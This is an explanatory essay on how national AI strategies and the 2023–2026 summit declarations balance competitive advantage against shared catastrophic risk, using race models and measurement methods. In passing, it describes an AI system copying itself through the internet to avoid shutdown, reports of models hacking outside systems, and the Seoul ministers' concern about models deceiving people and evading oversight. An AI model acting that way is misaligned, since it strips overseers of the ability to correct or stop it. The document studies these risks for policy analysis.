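# How national AI strategies weigh competitive advantage against shared catastrophic risk

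## What are governments weighing, and why might they weigh it unevenly?

A national AI strategy is a document setting out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. Since 2023 governments have added executive orders, laws, joint declarations and agreements with companies. Two concerns recur in these texts. The first is competitive advantage, a lead over other countries in AI capability, markets, standards or military power that mostly benefits the country holding it. The second is shared catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large harm to many countries, wherever the system came from.

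Both concerns centre on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can handle many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so few countries have a leading system.

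The attractions of leading in AI are fairly concrete. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), suggests that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly gain influence over standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The White House made a similar case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to GovCIO's summary, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan presents winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. Describing AI development this way, as a contest between countries that one of them will win, is called race framing.

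Catastrophic risk takes more explaining, because most of it has not happened. It can come from misuse, from accident or from loss of control.

Misuse occurs when someone intends harm and AI makes it easier to cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. A terrorist group that used similar methods to design a contagious pathogen would endanger every country, because contagious diseases can spread quickly across borders. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to assess how much practical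 obstacles, such as laboratory work, still hold attackers back.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that automated warfare could escalate by accident. Suppose two armies let AI systems defend their networks, and one system mistakes a fault for an attack and strikes back. The other system responds, and the exchange intensifies before any officer can step in.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a system that spreads copies of itself through the internet because being shut down would keep it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. By September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating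 ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems. This is the same kind of failure, though far less severe than a system nobody can switch off.

### The externality, in figures

An externality is a cost that falls on people who did not choose to create it, such as factory smoke drifting over a neighbouring town. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the idea to AI risks that affect people with no part in the activity. Some of those people live in countries that cannot examine the AI systems they import. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points to wide differences in governments' ability to audit and monitor AI.

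An example with invented figures shows how this affects a government's reasoning. A company wants to build a new model that would bring gains of 100, of which 70 would stay in its home country. The model also carries a 3% chance of a worldwide disaster that would cause a loss of 5,000, a tenth of it in the home country. The expected loss is therefore 150 for the world and 15 for the home country.

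| Who is counting | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | 70 | 15 | +55 |
| The world as a whole | 100 | 150 | −50 |

The home government approves the model, which is the right decision if it counts only its own people's gains and losses. It would refuse only if the chance of disaster rose above 14%, the point at which its expected loss equals its gain of 70. For the world as a whole, the break-even point is 2%. If the chance is between 2% and 14%, a government that counts only its own people will approve a model that leaves the world worse off in expectation. The thresholds differ sevenfold because the home country receives seven-tenths of the gains but bears only one-tenth of the losses. A country that bore the same share of the losses but received only a tenth of the gains would weigh a gain of 10 against an expected loss of 15, and would refuse.

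Governments sometimes exclude effects on foreigners as a matter of written policy. In the United States, the White House's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. The 2003 version had them consider domestic effects but not global ones, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*. The Obama administration departed from that approach when it put a price on carbon dioxide, whose damage is global. A 2023 revision let agencies count some effects on noncitizens living abroad, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* explains. In 2025 an executive order rescinded that revision and restored the 2003 text, as the economist Kenkel notes. Because the circular covers regulations, it suggests a habit of leaving out effects on foreigners but doesn't prove that anyone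 developed an AI strategy this way.

### If a rival would build it anyway

The example so far assumes that nobody else could build the model. Suppose a rival country will build a similar one and run the same 3% risk whatever the home government does. If the home government holds back, it gives up the gain of 70 and still faces the expected loss of 15, leaving a balance of −15 compared with +55 if it builds. Even if a second model added a separate 3% risk, the home country's expected loss would rise only to about 30, and building would still leave a balance of about +40.

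Abraham and colleagues modeled this predicament as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less risk mitigation. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the catastrophic risk.

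When the rival accelerates, c is already lost, so accelerating too is always the better reply. When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Everything turns on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable once each country expects it of the other. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x, the left side is 24, so the countries race if c is 20, while restraint can hold if c is 30. If both race, their odds of winning are still even, as they were at the slower pace, but each is worse off by c.

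The game assumes two identical countries that agree about the size of the risk, which is optimistic. In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the slower pace brings greater benefits in the meantime.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure two separate forces on companies, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which arises because each company bears only part of the risk its speed adds. In Gan's model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Removing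 the contest before the externality closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first, and it averages 65% over both orders.

These percentages deserve caution because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest's average share drops to 44%. Even then, a government could count every foreign life and still feel pressure to hurry.

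A country that pauses AI development alone can keep its lead only for a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries. After that, the leader is vulnerable. Both countries benefit if they pause together, provided each can detect a secret advance by the other in time to respond.

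### If the disaster would kill everyone

Extinction changes the home government's calculation because it would leave no country with anything. Suppose the worldwide loss in the invented example rises from 5,000 to 50,000, with a tenth of it again falling at home. At a 3% chance of extinction, the home country's expected loss is now 150 against a gain of 70, so even a wholly selfish government would refuse. But because that government ignores foreigners' losses, it would accept a chance of up to 1.4%, seven times the 0.2% that would be acceptable for the world as a whole. At a 1% chance, it would approve for an expected net gain of 20 at home, despite an expected net loss of 400 worldwide.

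*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's forum post of August 2026, argues that restraint can be in a country's own interest. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if AI escapes control, and q the chance that the winner loses control. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Above it, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause, however terrible it would be to lose the race. The hard part is assuring each country that the other will pause, because a country that expects its rival to build still does better by building.

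The weak point is the value of W. A reader objected that a leader might see advanced AI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who values victory as much as they fear doom has a cut-off of 50%.

The risk of a shared disaster also doesn't stop competitors from cutting corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a disaster wipes out every competitor's payoff. Competitors in the model still skimp on safety, because each cut improves their chance of winning and prompts rivals to cut safety too.

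Rendall and colleagues add two reasons why states might gamble. Officials who have never seen a superintelligent system tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Those who believe in it may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people during the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify prevention, without any special concern for the distant future. A government that neglects these risks may be failing its own citizens as well as foreigners.

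### What each kind of document can do

The arithmetic shows that a government could have reason to put advantage first. Whether that explains what governments did must be judged from the record, which consists of documents with very different legal force.

| Kind of document | Whom it binds | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy or action plan | Nobody directly; it guides the government's own departments | The government publishes a new one |
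| Executive order (United States) | Federal agencies, and companies only through them | A president signs another order |
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, companies included | The legislature amends or repeals it |
| Joint declaration | No state in law; it is a political promise | A state stops acting on it |
| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign, on their word | A company walks away |

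A national AI strategy usually gets its force from other measures, such as executive orders. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes the American plan as a guiding framework, and President Trump issued three executive orders with it. One limits which language models federal agencies may buy. It doesn't directly regulate companies, but those that want to sell to the government must meet its terms. The White House's 2026 legislative framework is weaker still. It would override state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists it as an unenacted proposal.

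Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly. President Biden signed the main American order on AI, number 14110, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. While in force, it applied mainly to the government itself, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 has lasted longer. It became law in January 2021 and, after two changes of president, is still in the US Code, which CustomsMobile reprints.

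A joint declaration can have effects without creating a legal duty. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England called for a shared body of evidence on AI risk, and Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment under that mandate.

Voluntary accords depend most on goodwill. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the US government's new term for AI and does not imply that a system surpasses humans. Basu reported that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

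The first wave of national AI strategies, from 2017 to 2022, dealt mostly with growth (research funding, skills and adoption) and ethics (privacy, fairness and transparency). China's 2017 plan already aimed at world leadership in AI. These strategies mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly, if at all. In Britain's 2021 strategy, for example, the government promised in one sentence to take the long-term risk of misaligned general AI seriously.

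## How can anyone measure what a strategy puts first?

Readers who judge that early strategies mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly are relying on their own reading, and others could weigh the same pages differently. To get results that are easier to check, researchers have counted words, coded passages by subject, grouped whole documents by theme and compared concrete measures. These methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same text.

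### Counting words

Word counting is the quickest method. The analyst picks some words that suggest competition and some that suggest danger, counts how often they appear in the document, and divides by its length.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) make a good trial because they are very different. The declaration has 1,135 words without its list of countries, and the plan has roughly 8,500 without its contents list, running heads and footnotes. In the table, "win" includes "winning" and "won", and "risk" includes "risks". One of the plan's 16 uses of "risk" is in a footnote.

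| Word | Declaration: uses | Per 1,000 words | Action Plan: uses | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| race | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.1 |
| win | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.7 |
| dominance | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.8 |
| leadership | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.7 |
| safety | 12 | 10.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 15.9 | 16 | 1.9 |

The broad contrast between the two documents is clear, but the details are less certain. "Catastrophic" appears only once in the declaration, but the declaration is so short that the word's rate is higher than that of "dominance", which appears seven times in the plan. Rates can therefore make a single mention in a short text look like a theme.

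Counting words also leaves out their context. One of the plan's nine mentions of a race refers to the space race, and one use of "dominance" is part of the name of the National Energy Dominance Council. One use of "high risk" refers to chips ending up in the wrong countries. The White House can describe a contest without using any of the chosen words, as it does when it proposes denying "foreign adversaries" access to computing power.

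The result can also depend on which copy of a strategy is measured. The copy in the AGORA archive, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts at the first policy chapter and so omits the introduction, which contains six of the plan's nine uses of "race". The government's web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will reap "economic and security benefits", while the plan itself calls the benefits "economic and military".

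The count for "safety" is the most misleading. The word appears in the plan only in the phrase "safety-critical", but the White House covered much of the subject under security. It gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the job of checking whether these models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It called for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also proposed that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer, a measure that matters for preventing an engineered pandemic.

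The comparison itself is also flawed. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed the declaration. A text meant for both the American and Chinese governments would not call on one of them to win, so its counts of zero for "race" and "dominance" are weak evidence of what either government wanted at home. A fairer test would compare one national plan with another, or one declaration with the next.

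### Coding passages by hand

Coding classifies passages by meaning instead of by wording. Researchers draw up a list of categories, read each document, and mark where each category applies. A coder with a category for biological weapons would mark the rule on synthetic DNA wherever it appeared.

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, used 12 categories to record the objectives of 20 national strategies. They took eight from earlier research and added four as they read. Two coders worked independently, then discussed their disagreements and sent difficult cases to a third researcher. Before those discussions, their agreement on what each strategy contained was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a respectable score on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance alone and 1 is perfect agreement.

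Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90% and ethical AI in 85%. International collaboration appeared in 65% and national security in 45%.

The last two figures can't show that governments put cooperation ahead of rivalry. A promise to exchange researchers with a friendly country counts as international collaboration but has little to do with preventing a shared disaster. Rivalry can fall under economic competitiveness, which nearly every strategy included. The percentages also record only whether a strategy includes an objective, so a sentence counts as much as a chapter. When Azin and Zandhessami looked at depth, they found that many governments mentioned ethical AI without elaborating much.

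None of the twelve categories is catastrophic risk, so the sentence about misaligned general AI in Britain's 2021 strategy, which is in the sample, had no category of its own. Azin and Zandhessami give the sample's range as 2017 to 2025, but the strategies they list date from March 2017 to September 2021. The "third wave" they describe, from 2021 to 2025, seems to rest on three documents from 2021. Their percentages give a reasonable picture of what governments wanted before ChatGPT but are a poor guide to anything later.

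A larger sample solves only some of this. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies from 205 states and found 95 published ones. They coded 74 of these, along with three regional strategies, for goals, approaches and principles, using categories drawn from the texts. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 and ethical use of AI in 68. Because nearly every strategy includes both, their presence can't show which governments put either one first. The strategies differed more on human rights and on giving the public a part in decisions.

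Finer coding helps when subjects overlap. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers coded documents line by line and could give one passage several labels. This way, a test for weapons-related abilities can count as both a security measure and a safety measure. The researchers flagged doubtful cases for one another and an editor checked samples, but they acknowledged that such coding is a matter of interpretation. Researchers can also treat risk as a separate dimension, as *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) does for thirteen African countries and the African Union.

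### Grouping strategies by theme

Clustering starts by scoring each document on several themes. An algorithm then groups documents with similar scores, and the researcher works out what the documents in each group have in common.

Antoine and Chalmers compared the priorities of 56 countries' AI strategies in *How countries write their AI futures*, a May 2026 article for LSE Business Review. They took each country's most recent strategy from x.Machina, a policy database they co-founded, and scored it on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores do not depend on particular keywords, so two governments can receive similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. The strategies fell into four clusters.

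| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

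The clusters don't match the division commentators often make between an American model built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Members of the European Union appear in every cluster, and China's cluster includes India and Japan, which are not usually seen as following a Chinese model. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that these three models are a poor guide to what a country's strategy emphasises.

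That seems right for the eight themes they chose, but those themes don't include military power, catastrophic risk or rivalry between states. Two governments could disagree completely about whether AI is a race to win and still end up in the same cluster because they write about data and public services in similar proportions. The result is good evidence that governments share domestic priorities across the usual blocs, but almost no evidence of how they weigh advantage against shared danger.

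The United States is in the cluster labelled "Climate + Data" based on the Action Plan, even though in that plan the White House rejects "radical climate dogma" and wants references to climate change removed from a federal guide to AI risk. A label describes what a cluster's members tend to share and may not fit every one, so it isn't reliable evidence of a particular government's position.

A country's place also depends on which of its documents the researcher picks. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 plan for the United States, and they expect that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map. They did not include the later text among the 56, so they have not measured this. Their expectation is plausible because the plan covers all of AI policy, while the recommendations are a short request to Congress. A government that writes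 a strategy for one purpose and a bill for another will probably sound different in each, even if its priorities stay the same.

### Comparing obligations

A government can name a danger without doing anything about it, so some researchers look for concrete requirements, such as mandatory tests or reports.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering both competition and catastrophe. It studies 684 American federal documents from the AGORA archive, dated between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored every document on 24 risks. The lowest score meant the document did not mention the risk, and the middle score meant it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures. The highest score required measures with clear procedures, typically taking up at least a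 paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |

Competition gets more than twice as many mentions as weapons and mass harm, but slightly fewer detailed measures. Counting only mentions would therefore give an analyst the wrong idea of where the federal government had been specific. Loss of control trails both topics on either count. Only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, and ten of those contain detailed measures.

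Hung and colleagues define competitive dynamics, the category in the first row, as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. Because the category describes a risk, a document that only calls for America to win should not count towards it. The 251 documents are therefore not 251 examples of race framing. Some may also be included by mistake, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose project produced the scores, found that the model tends to overstate coverage where there is little. In notes to its *AI Governance Map*, the initiative also rejects the result for another category, governance failure, because the model applied that category incorrectly.

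The human check on the model was small. The pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains AGORA. The appendix by Hung and colleagues also swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. This is probably a printing error, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the 112 documents in the table would be about fraud.

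Even if every document were scored perfectly, problems would remain. The 684 documents include bills that never became law, and a minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that don't mention AI, though these may still bind AI companies. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a policy measure detailed on paper may achieve little in practice.

Their study covers only one country. No published study appears to have coded a broad set of national strategies for both race framing and catastrophic risk, perhaps partly because researchers tend to draw their categories from earlier strategies and studies, in which catastrophe hardly featured.

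### Four questions for every document

Without such a study, the best option is to put the same questions to each document and quote the wording that answers them. Four questions cover most of what matters here:

1. What is the document's stated purpose?
2. Which risks does it name, and whose risks are they?
3. What does it require of developers?
4. What does it offer other states?

The second half of question two matters because governments may run the same test for different reasons. A government can test a model for weapons-related abilities to protect its own territory, to protect everyone, or to find out what an enemy will soon have. In the Action Plan, the White House justifies such testing by saying that the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the plan also justifies research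 on understanding and controlling AI on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in national security work. Other countries may well benefit from both measures, but the stated reason for each is American national security.

The questions give a more useful comparison of the two documents in the word count than the rates did. The declaration's stated purpose is AI that is safe "for the good of all", while the plan's is global dominance. The signatories at Bletchley called many AI risks international, whereas the White House wrote mostly about risks to the United States. On question four, the declaration promises joint research, and the plan offers American technology to countries that join an American alliance. The two are close on question three, because neither obliges a company to test a frontier model before releasing it, even though one uses "safety" twelve times and the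 other uses it once.

A single score would hide how much attention a strategy gives to each concern. Suppose an analyst adds points for attention to competitive advantage and subtracts points for attention to shared risk. A government that devotes 30 pages to each scores zero, and so does one that ignores both. Antoine and Chalmers face a version of this problem because one of their measures is the balance between ethics-and-regulation language and growth-and-innovation language. They reduce it by using a second measure and by clustering on all eight themes, which puts the strategies that say little about anything in a separate group.

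A single score also requires someone to decide how many paragraphs about winning equal one compulsory safety test, and there is no agreed way to do that. Keeping the answers separate avoids this decision and makes changes easier to follow. A government might stop mentioning shared risk but keep the tests, or keep mentioning it but remove the duties behind it. Either change could look like a general decline in concern for safety if the answers were combined into one number.

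The four questions also have weaknesses. The answers depend on judgement, so someone who wanted a particular answer could select passages to support it. They also can't be plotted on a graph. Published documents omit whatever a government keeps secret, which matters most for military AI, and they don't show how much the government spent on carrying out its plans. But readers can settle disagreements about the answers by going back to the text. If two analysts disagree about whether a plan binds developers, they should be able to check whether it contains a clause that does.

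## What did states agree at Bletchley, and what became of it at later summits?

Since 2023 governments have held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced at least one joint text. Negotiators often reused earlier wording, so comparing the texts shows which clauses they kept, softened or dropped. The signatories also changed each time.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
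|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

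The New Delhi figures come from the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The strongest warning in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is in its fourth paragraph: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories thought this harm could come from people deliberately misusing a frontier model, or from a model not doing what its operators intend, which the drafters called an issue of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought the risks were hard to predict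 because nobody fully understands what these models can do. The warning gives no probability and describes no particular disaster, but China signed the declaration and has not signed as blunt a summit text since.

The signatories wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and so "best addressed through international cooperation". This is close to the externality argument.

The signatories didn't follow the argument to its conclusion. In the same paragraph they asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and later they accepted that policies may differ with national circumstances. Each government therefore kept the right to decide how much risk its own companies could take. Signing at Bletchley would not have stopped the home government in the invented example from approving its model.

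The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. It did not require companies to test their systems, report anything or wait for permission. The governments promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and the words "as appropriate" let each one judge when to act.

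The declaration offered other states an international network of research on frontier safety and another meeting in 2024. The signatories also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but didn't promise any. Separately, a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had launched the world's first AI safety institute, a public body for testing advanced models, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks.

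The signatories were a broad group for a first attempt. They included the United States, China, the EU and the larger European states, as well as India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024, but Russia has not signed.

### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, at a summit co-hosted by South Korea and Britain, the leaders of a much smaller group agreed a declaration. The group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) contains no sentence about catastrophic harm. Safety is now one of three "inter-related goals", ranked equally with innovation and inclusivity. The leaders also added the aim to "protect and promote democratic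 values", which China would have found hard to sign.

The leaders still treated the risks as shared, recognising that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI". They also backed the new safety institutes. In an annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety.

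Anyone who read only the leaders' text would conclude that catastrophic risk had slipped off the agenda within half a year. The ministers' text of the following day points the other way. In Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of "severe" risk in more detail than any summit text before or since:

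- A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- A model might evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, by deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

"Severe" is a milder word than "catastrophic", but the Seoul version is more useful to a regulator. Unlike "potential for catastrophic harm", it describes something an institute can test, such as whether a model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent.

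The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, meaning the level at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government, a co-host, opened its closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this plan. The ministers expected their safety institutes to share methods and test data and to write testing guidelines together. These were statements of intent and did not bind any state or company.

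China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join it either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined after not signing at Bletchley. The most detailed text on shared danger therefore did not include China, one of the two countries whose companies were most likely to create that danger.

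A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign voluntary commitments in Seoul, along with 15 other firms including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable".

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. It tests its model, finds that the model can do this, and trains it to refuse. If people can still get past the refusals, the company must find a stronger safeguard. If no safeguard brings the risk below the company's threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

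No government has promised anything comparable in a summit text. But each company sets its own risk threshold, takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold commercially sensitive details. A company that fears losing to a rival has reason to set a lenient threshold, and no outsider can force it to choose a stricter one. Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai also joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

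### Paris, February 2025

The thresholds were due at the Paris summit. The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan to write them. It also doesn't mention severe risk, biological weapons or loss of human oversight.

France and India chaired the summit, and its stated purpose was to "advance the public interest" and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. The signatories called only one thing a risk, AI's threat to "information integrity" through false and manipulated content. They also worried about concentrated markets, energy use and the effect on jobs, among other things. These problems are real, and some cross borders, but none is a sudden disaster.

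The signatories mention Bletchley and Seoul in one sentence of the statement, where they call the summits "essential" to cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic drafting, "note" is about the weakest way to mention something. The statement contains no requests or requirements for developers.

Its offers to other states were more concrete than anything at Bletchley. The founding members launched a platform to fund and support public-interest AI projects, with help on data, computing power and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs. They reaffirmed support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations.

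China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the whole of the EU signed. ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are not on the list either, so six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are missing.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest statement of the American position in a speech to the summit on February 11. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that European rules already burdened American companies. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments and promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard. He said that not all safety concerns would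 be dropped, but that the focus had to be on opportunity.

This framed AI as a race, at a meeting in a summit series that Britain had founded to discuss shared danger. Vance did not go through the statement clause by clause, but an American official with these views would dislike that it made "coordination in international governance" one of its main priorities and that China had signed it.

The United States appeared to want the statement to say less about governance, whereas Britain appeared to want it to say more about danger. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

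The text supports Britain on both points, since it doesn't contain the phrase "national security" and its passages on governance are vague. But the explanation is less convincing because Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which is weaker on both. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute as part of a wider change in its policy.

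Critics thought the summit had neglected the most serious risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and wanted governments to treat the security risks of advanced AI with more urgency, but his first demand was that democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Many national strategies similarly combine concern about shared risk with the pursuit of competitive advantage.

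The organisers replied that earlier summits had neglected inclusion and public benefit, which is only partly true of the earlier texts. The Bletchley signatories used the word "inclusive" six times and welcomed policies that could help developing countries, and inclusivity is one of the three main parts of the Seoul ministers' statement. The organisers have a better case on substance, because the earlier texts contained good wishes on these subjects, whereas Paris produced a platform that could spend money and was the first of the summits to discuss energy. But adding those subjects didn't require leaving out severe risk, since the Seoul ministers had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in a single document.

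### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first of these summits in the global South. The United States, China, Britain, the EU, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed the summit's declaration. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list of endorsers.

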